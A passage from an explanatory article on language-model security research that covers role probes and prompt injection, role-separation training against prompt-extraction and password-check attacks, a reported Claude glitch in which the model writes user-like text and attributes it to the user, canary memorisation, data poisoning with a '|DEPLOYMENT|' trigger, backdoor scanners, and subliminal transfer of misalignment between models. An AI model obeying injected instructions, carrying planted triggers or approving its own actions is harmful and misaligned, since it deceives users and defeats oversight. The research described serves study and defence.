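An 85% reading is the probe's probability, not the model's. The probe has to divide 100% among the roles it was trained on, so it can't classify unlabelled text as having no role. It could still have spread its probability over several roles, but it consistently picked the one that matched the style.

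Showing that the model acts on what the probe measures is harder. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then changed the model's internal state while leaving the text alone, using 16 requests that the model ought to refuse. Pushing the state along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's reading but had little effect on whether the model complied. A direction built specifically to change compliance hardly worked either, so the method was too weak for the first result to count as evidence against the theory.

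Replacing the whole internal state over a passage cut compliance from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford also found that about 95% of the internal difference between reasoning-style passages and plainer rewordings lay outside the directions the probe uses, and that the probe no longer predicted compliance among passages of the same style. Both findings suggest that the probe may only detect something that accompanies the real cause.

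One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions are indeed measurements, not the cause. The argument that confusion about roles causes obedience rests on a different experiment, which kept an instruction fixed and varied only the text around it. How strongly the probe read the instruction as user text, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted whether the model obeyed. The author argues that any hidden factor that could explain this would have to be part of role identity itself. This is a reasonable argument for some role-like cause, but its location in the network is still unknown.

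Different probes on the same model can also measure different things. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals on 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. They adapted the role probe to measure how much outside text looked like system text. On Qwen3.6, it ranked a random injected prompt above a random harmless one 82% of the time if the model obeyed the injection, but only 63% if it didn't. A detector trained to recognise injected prompts showed the opposite pattern, scoring 64% when the injection succeeded and 90% when it failed. Both patterns also appeared on Gemma 4, though the role probe's difference was small (80% against 76%). So a detector can be good at finding injections and still miss many of those that work.

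Gupta and Tembey also cite an earlier study of 634 cases in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in the input of Qwen3-8B. In 47% of these cases, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

Developers can train models to respect role labels, but good results don't show that a model has learned to use them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples meant to teach the ranking of roles. They then gave it system prompts with rules about what to refuse, plus a sentence telling it to ignore those rules. When the sentence was in the user's message, the model should have disregarded it, and it refused 99.8% of the time. When the sentence was in the developer's instructions, the model still refused 99.2% of the time. The original model had refused 100% and 74%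 of the time in these two cases, so the training had made it less sensitive to who was speaking. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to refuse whenever it saw that kind of sentence.

To study this without attack phrases in the training data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples where the user's text could pass for an instruction. In one, the system prompt contains an instruction to classify the answer to a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question. They then tested with real attempts to extract a system prompt or get past a password check.

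The fine-tuned model did much better than the original but still made some simple mistakes. For example, it would follow a user's request to check grammar, which resembled the system tasks in its training data, even when the system prompt had set a different task. When the researchers swapped the system and user texts in their validation examples, the model's answers stayed largely the same because it was relying on the type of task rather than the label. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that followed the text under the system label, helped a great deal.

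The model could still use another shortcut, which was to follow whatever instruction came near the start of the text. In one test, the system prompt instructed the model to say whether the user's text contained a password, and the user's text was written to make the model say something else. The model was always right when the system prompt began with the password instruction. When a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first, accuracy fell below 50%. It fell much less when those sentences came after the instruction. The model also followed the instruction less reliably when empty tokens came before it or when only its position numbers were changed, so the cause was the instruction's distance from the start of the text.

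A developer would give little thought to adding a polite opening line to a system prompt, but probes of a model's internal activations suggest that a text's position can affect which role the model assigns to it. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that unlabelled text at the very start got a system-role reading near 100%, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens in got about 5%.

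Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels are simply too faint a signal. Models see few of them in their early training, whereas they are already good at marking the first tokens of a text, perhaps because of the surplus attention there. Training the embeddings of the label markers hardly helped. Their remedy changes the position numbers instead, leaving a fixed gap between system and user text during fine-tuning. With a gap of 512, the user label in the Llama prompt above starts at position 521 instead of 9. Every user token then carries a sign of its role, and the user can't imitate it by writing differently. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B handled each kind of attack correctly:

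| Attack | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With position gap | With swapped examples, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the prompt by asking for a summary | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Extract the prompt by asking the model to ignore its instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Extract the prompt, attacks from an online game | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Get past the password check | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

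Against these attacks, the swapped examples did at least as well as the gap in every comparison. But they fix only one shortcut, so Wang and colleagues combined them with the gap and tested the models with extra sentences before the main instruction. Llama and Gemma both did better with the gap than without it on every attack. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% to 97%, slightly below the 98% it reached after ordinary fine-tuning. These are small models from 2024 with two roles, and an agent has to keep more roles apart.

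### "See the below"

In late July 2026, users of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 found that the words "see the below" and a dash could produce very odd replies. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) reports that the replies first looked like other people's prompts, but concludes that the model was completing the user's unfinished message. When asked why it had written the text, Claude consistently said that the user had sent it.

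*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes several hundred such replies. In the first, Claude responded normally, saying that nothing had arrived. A retry with the same prompt produced a short biography of Nicholls's late father, and a later retry produced a request to rewrite a story about a duck and make it "more mature and dark". Claude had access to saved notes from earlier chats, which explains some of the personal details.

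These are forum reports, and attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. One person failed more than 30 times on the website but succeeded through the developer interface, while another got the effect about 70% of the time with one version of the prompt. The effect seemed not to occur on some accounts, and people disagreed about which kind of dash worked. Opus 4.8 was also affected. Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August and found no public comment from Anthropic.

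Nicholls considers a leak of other users' prompts very unlikely, since the replies were full of phrases Claude often uses and details from Nicholls's own life. One commenter on the original post suggested a problem with role perception, in which the model continues the user's turn even after the label that starts the assistant's turn. If the text sounded like a user's, this would also explain why Claude later attributed it to the user. But nobody has published a probe of Opus 5's internal state, and the model might instead continue an unfinished message because it first learned to predict text.

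Similar mix-ups happen in ordinary work. *Edward James Young's Shortform* reproduces a coding session in which Claude mistook a message for the user's, and the user had to reply, "I didn't type that". Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. This is particularly risky for agents, because people use the user role to approve consequential actions, and a model that makes this mistake could in effect approve its own actions.

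### Testing the label

A reviewer who reads a transcript sees separate speakers and may assume that the model keeps them apart too. One can test this by changing only the labels, as Wang and colleagues did when they swapped system and user texts, and seeing how the answer changes. If the answer should change but doesn't, the model is relying on something other than the label. It also helps to move the main instruction further down the system prompt, since a test with short prompts would have missed the position shortcut.

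Reviewers with access to a model's internal state could detect injections by comparing each token's label with the probe's reading and flagging disagreements, as Ye and colleagues propose. This would be unreliable as the only alarm, since Gupta and Tembey's version ranked injected prompts above harmless ones only 71% of the time on Qwen3.6 and 77% on Gemma 4. For approvals, a simpler safeguard is for the software around an agent to record which messages the user typed and check that record before letting the agent delete a file or send a payment.

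## Rare strings in training data: memorised sequences and planted triggers

Glitch tokens cause errors because they almost never appear in a model's training data. A string of ordinary tokens that appears there a few times can cause the opposite problem, because the model may learn it too well. The model may reproduce the rest of the string exactly when given the first part, or change its behaviour whenever the string appears in a prompt. A person reading the same text would probably forget the string within a minute.

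### Measuring memorisation

The usual way to measure memorisation was already in use in 2018. For *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on five megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. When they gave the trained model that sentence up to the third digit, it produced the other six. The network was much smaller than its training data, so it can't have stored all of the text, but it had stored a number that didn't help it predict anything else.

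To measure memorisation, researchers insert random sequences called canaries into the training data. For example, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017", with the nine digits chosen at random. After training, they ranked it against all other possible sentences of this form by the probability the model gave each one. The ranking is necessary because probability alone mostly reflects how natural a text is. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second was in its training data.

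The exposure of a canary is

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2\text{rank}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates. Nine digits allow $10^9$ candidates, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 29.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. A number that the model never saw can land anywhere in the ranking, so its exposure is as likely to be below 1 as above it. In the experiment, the true number ranked first. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it in a single digit.

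Asking the model to finish the sentence would not have revealed this, because the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the canary starts with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the same formula to test fine-tuned models, because the formula detects slight increases in a secret's probability even when the model's output shows no sign of memorisation.

The number of repetitions needed for memorisation depends on the rest of the training. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one insertion made the canary about 1,000 times as likely as chance, and the model memorised it completely after four. Models often go through their training data several times, so a canary inserted once can be processed more than once. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish sentences in e-mails, which was trained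 on more than a billion word sequences. A canary inserted once left no measurable trace, and after 10,000 insertions the exposure was only 10, far too low to extract it.

In the small network, exposure rose well before the model started to fit its training data at the expense of new text, and it peaked when the model was at its best on new text. Memorisation is therefore not a symptom of training for too long, and stopping early does not prevent it. Only a training method with formal privacy guarantees removed the problem completely, and it made the model somewhat less accurate.

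### Repetition, size and rarity

Later work has found that repeated text is easier to extract. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in this research and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation and often improves the model. According to a survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), the probability of exact reproduction also rises by orders of magnitude as sequences grow from 50 to 950 tokens.

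Model size only partly predicts how much a model memorises. Within a family of models, the share of text memorised rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, but *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds large differences between families and no rule that more capable models memorise more. Size can also reverse the effect of other factors. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), large models were less likely to memorise structurally complex sequences after a moderate number of repetitions, while small models tended to memorise them.

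Whether rare text is easier or harder to memorise is still unclear. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorise. At every setting, continuations of common sequences had lower surprisal than those of rare ones. But common text is more predictable even without memorisation, and surprisal alone doesn't separate prediction from memory. Carlini and colleagues compared each canary with alternatives for this reason. Stronger pressure also lowered the surprisal of sequences that occurred only once, which is the more useful result for rare strings.

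*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several measures of memorisation on artificial languages and finds that they give contradictory results for the most and least frequent strings. One of them, counterfactual memorisation, applies the idea of counterfactual effect to training data. It measures how much a model's predictions would change if a particular example had been missing from its training. By this measure, models had already memorised many strings when they had learned the language as well as they ever would, so some memorisation seems unavoidable.

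A reviewer can't tell by reading training data which strings a model will memorise. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found models preferentially memorise nouns, numbers and special characters. Numbers and special characters are probably among the first things a human reader forgets. Developers can insert canaries before training and measure their exposure afterwards to estimate how strongly the model memorises strings of the same kind.

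### Triggers and the number of poisoned documents

Models memorise numbers by accident, but people can also add text to the training data deliberately to change what a model learns. Researchers call this data poisoning. It may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The model behaves normally in ordinary use and tests.

Much of the training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each training set included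 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The effect of the 250 documents was about the same in the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, as in the 13-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.00016%.

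In a second set of experiments, the trigger made an existing model, Pythia-6.9B, switch from English to German. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

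Researchers have not settled why more clean text doesn't dilute the effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution. The trigger's rarity may also help the attacker, since clean documents without the trigger do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

### What a sample of the data can catch

A fixed number is much worse for reviewers than a fixed share. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads 10,000 at random and recognises every poisoned document. In the formula from the first section, $f$ is 250 divided by a billion and $q$ is 1, so the chance of meeting at least one is

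$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.0025$$

or one in 400. If 0.1% of the corpus were poisoned, the same reviewer would almost certainly meet an example, however large the corpus was:

| Documents in the corpus | Chance with 250 poisoned documents | Chance with 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 22% | over 99.99% |
| 100 million | 2.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | over 99.99% |
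| 10 billion | 0.025% | over 99.99% |

To have an even chance of finding a planted document in the corpus of a billion, the reviewer would have to read about 2.8 million documents. At a minute each, that would take more than five years without a break. This estimate optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises every planted document they read. Documents full of gibberish are hard to overlook, but a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a fluent document that contains an unusual phrase.

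Programs can read the whole corpus, but a perplexity filter would probably have the same trouble with fluent poison as with fluent suffixes.

The experiments don't show that such an attack would work on a commercial assistant. They tested simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching languages, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models.

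Other behaviours can be harder to plant. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 models to have backdoors, using training data in which 1% to 10% of examples were poisoned. Their most successful attempt with each model to make answers negative in tone worked on 85% of triggered prompts in Qwen3-4B, but on only 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B. There was no clear trend with model size.

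### Searching a model for its trigger

People who download an open model usually have no access to its training data, and checking the data would not reveal a backdoor that somebody had added by editing the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can detect this kind of tampering. Testing the model's behaviour would expose the backdoor only if the tester happened to include the trigger. Further safety training may leave the backdoor in place, as Anthropic found with models it called sleeper agents.

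*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses memorisation to find the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the label that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 settings for how the software picks tokens. The model then tends to write out examples from its fine-tuning data. In tests on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the output matched poisoned examples more closely and more often than clean ones.

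A program next collects the fragments that recur in this output and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores them on three signs of a trigger. The first is in the attention weights. Tokens in a trigger attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt pays them very little attention. Someone who judged the trigger by the attention it receives from the other words would therefore think it unimportant, even though it determines the answer. The second sign is a fall in entropy, because the model becomes more certain of what to write. The third is that its usual answer becomes improbable:

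$$D=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the fragment, and $p_t$ is its prediction at step $t$ with the fragment in front. $D$ is the average surprisal of those tokens when the fragment is present, and a trigger raises it.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best fragments on other questions. If a fragment makes the model give nearly the same reply to questions about the capital of France and the colour of the sky, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write code, it checks whether the fragment at least doubles the rate of security flaws. The results for 47 backdoored models were:

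| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | Repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 2 of 2 |
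| Phi-4-mini | Write insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Write insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it failed, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the output or didn't rank the trigger among the top ten. Sometimes it returned another memorised string instead, such as the hostile sentence itself.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. The trigger for the fixed sentence was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, five tokens in all. In the Gemma models, a single one of these tokens set off the behaviour about half the time. Approximate triggers don't work on every backdoor, however. Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on their models and mostly got normal behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact string.

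A more serious doubt is whether the scanner would work when only a tiny share of the training data is poisoned. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the hostile sentence contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Nobody has yet shown that a model would also leak a trigger from 250 documents in a huge corpus. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents the scanner to a wider audience, adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

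### Testing candidates one by one

Hughes and colleagues assume instead that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about. One of their triggers was "pls", which most people would take for ordinary politeness. They mixed the planted trigger with about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

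That comes to about 3.6 million prompts for one combination, and longer triggers would multiply the candidates. A real search would also be harder because the researchers made sure the trigger was on the list and put the candidates where it had been in training. Automated searches of the kind that produce adversarial suffixes found other strings that made the model misbehave, but never the planted trigger.

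Such strings also make the ranking less reliable. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token got the model to answer 53% of harmful requests. In one Qwen3-4B model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the planted trigger ranking first was uninformative. A model that misbehaves this easily is suspicious in itself, but a reviewer can't infer a backdoor from one successful string.

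To separate planted triggers from the rest, Hughes and colleagues look inside the model. They calculate a number $\sigma_1$, which measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the way a behaviour such as refusal depends on the model's weights. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and lowers this number. They compare its value with and without candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}$$

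Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false ones and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

Finding a trace of a trigger may not be enough to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch language after a trigger. It identifies internal features that separate triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but some of these features do not control the behaviour, a problem that also came up with the role probes. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal states along a direction built from general questions. This worked no better than using random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs this defence doesn't know the trigger.

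### Triggers that are not fixed strings

A trigger can also be a subject or a manner of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the Haystack scanner on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text, a plain question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. The test used short texts and one sampling setting, so it is not a full trial of the scanner, but it suggests that memorised text is a poor guide to triggers of this kind.

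Triggers based on meaning may be easier to set off by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained models on various phrases for Joe Biden, and in Llama-3.1-8B the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also produced the unwanted behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. A defender could notice that the names of prominent American politicians set off the behaviour without being able to tell which politician the attacker chose. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to the meaning that triggers it. This worked in models with toy backdoors but not in more realistic ones.

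In some attacks the task itself is the trigger. For example, a model might insert a certain name whenever someone asks for a short poem and behave normally otherwise. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for such attacks by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. They give both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and select the three tasks where the models' predictions differ most. Harmless fine-tuning changes predictions too, so they search the answers to those three tasks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the original's. If one turns up in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, they classify that model as poisoned.

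In tests that included 216 poisoned models, the method gave few false alarms on clean models, and it detected attacks better the more reliably they worked. It needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the right one. A human reviewer who read a single poem would have no reason to object to a name in it. The repetition is visible only across many answers, and only comparison with the original model reveals that fine-tuning introduced it. The method also relies on recurring words, so it is less suited to finding a general trait that a model picks up from data without a trigger.

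## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through data that looks meaningless

A reviewer who opens a poisoned document can notice signs such as gibberish or an odd phrase. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described training data with no such signs. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on those lists, it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

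Distillation is training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of a model, and they often filter the teacher's outputs first to remove anything unwanted. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait of the teacher from outputs unrelated to that trait, so filtering for it removes nothing.

### The owl experiment

The teacher's system prompt contains sentences such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The researchers then ask the teacher to continue a short list of numbers, and it replies with something like "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts out as the same model, without the system prompt, and trains on the remaining lists. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions such as "Name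 your favorite animal using only one word."

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of teachers with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. That student also trained on number lists, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the difference. Students trained on code also picked up their teacher's favourite.

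The same method passed on misalignment as well as harmless animal preferences. The teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with unobjectionable reasoning. The student again became misaligned, while students of normal teachers did not.

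The researchers checked whether the filter had missed any hints of the traits. They asked language models to classify the data, and they put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait by reading them. Neither method detected the traits reliably. The researchers also read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits.

The better evidence comes from changing the student model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a hint about owls that any reader could understand, a different model should have picked it up too. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did affect students based on GPT-4o, and vice versa, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

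### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student and teacher started from identical weights (the model's internal numbers), one small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, never moves the student away from the teacher and, except in special cases, moves it closer.

The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let $J_x$ describe how the outputs for input $x$ respond to small changes in the weights. For small changes, the student's first update $\mathbf{d}$ is approximately as follows, in a form adapted from Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*:

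$$\mathbf{d}\approx\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^{\top}J_x\big]\,\boldsymbol{\Delta},\qquad \mathbf{d}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}\approx\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J_x\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The second expression is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, whatever the inputs. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output for the input (a, b) is the first weight times a plus the second times b. If learning a trait raised the teacher's weights by 2 and 1, the teacher's output on the unrelated input (1, 3) is 2 + 3 = 5 higher than the student's. Training the student to close this gap moves its weights in the direction 5·(1, 3) = (5, 15), so both weights go up, as the teacher's did. On the input (1, −2), the outputs are equal, so the student's weights don't change.

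The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point and that the step is sufficiently small. It doesn't establish how far the student moves over a whole training run, or whether the trait will show in the student's answers. It also applies to teachers whose weights have changed, but the owl teacher differs from the student only in its prompt.

An experiment with small image classifiers fits the theorem more closely. The teacher and student networks each have ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, and the student then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. If both networks started from the same weights, the student recognises digits well above chance, although its training included no images of digits.

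Later work has shown that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small open model, that differ in their starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did:

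| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Gains between different models were real but mostly tiny. A few were large, up to 61.1 points in the last row, so using a teacher from another family lowers the risk but does not remove it.

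### Where the signal is

One proposed explanation is that traits pass through pairs of tokens that the model cannot fully separate. The vocabulary has far more entries than the internal state has dimensions, so the output embeddings can't all be independent, and a state that makes "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens more likely. Zur and colleagues called these entangled tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) recounts their example, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and putting "087" in a prompt can make the model favour owls. A teacher model that favours owls would thus write certain numbers slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would come to favour owls.

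However, Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the preference from data without entangled tokens. They traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Suppose an owl teacher and a cat teacher both continue a list with 384 and 120, and then the owl teacher writes 912 and the cat teacher writes 417. Only the third number distinguishes the two teachers. When the researchers left these positions out of training, most of the transfer disappeared. A person can't find these positions from the owl teacher's list alone, because 912 looks no more significant than 384.

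Whether the order of the numbers matters is less clear. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, keeping only the frequencies with which the teacher chose its first number. In Pythia-160M, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, but in the larger OLMo-1B they produced only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on chat models, shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect. A reviewer could find a shift in frequencies by counting, but would still have to learn what it means.

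These accounts locate the signal in the data, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside the models. It found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state. The student learns a similar vector because that is an easy way to imitate the teacher's number sequences, and this vector then affects its answers about animals. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in the trained student removed more than half of the effect.

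This also helps predict which traits will pass. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the model didn't make it prefer the animal, and neither did training on the teacher's numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several predictors across 12 settings with one Qwen model. The effect of the teacher's vector correlated with the observed transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. The correlation for a measure based on entangled tokens was only −0.13 to 0.44, so entanglement seems to be at most part of the explanation.

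### Is it an artefact of adapters?

Most experiments on open models don't change all of a model's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains a small addition, the adapter:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ has 1,000 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 1,000 columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. At rank 8, the adapter has 16,000 numbers to train, compared with a million in the full matrix.

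In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the LoRA adapter produces the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always using Qwen's default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The table gives the share of answers that contained "wolf" under three prompts. Before training, the model's preference for wolves was 8.9%.

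| Adapter rank | Default prompt, as in training | Empty prompt | Prompt naming ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% | 19.5% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

In the first column, the effect rises with rank and then falls, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The other two columns barely change with rank. The contrast between prompts was even sharper after training with the ChatGPT prompt. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under the Qwen prompt.

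Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on at some tokens and off at others. For cats and eagles, turning it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect, while turning it on at every other token restored very little. In these cases the model's name triggers the preference, though few reviewers would look closely at a standard line containing that name.

The claim about rank has not held up. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, although small adapters need larger adjustments. They reproduced the rise and fall using that single rate. But when they used the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank grew.

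The effect does not require an adapter either. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia-160M without an adapter.

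Feng and colleagues think that a student with few lists and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists. A small adapter, a penalty on large changes or a greater variety of lists makes memorising harder, so the student instead learns the teacher's general tendency and picks up the preference too. With higher-rank adapters, repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect as using new lists. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the strongest transfer, so their figures show how large the effect can be rather than what an ordinary training run would produce.

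The other half of the objection still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training. Their results therefore don't settle how much the effect depends on the prompt. A developer who tests a student under a new system prompt may find no sign of the trait, which may then appear when a user restores the old prompt.

### Paraphrases, related traits and pictures

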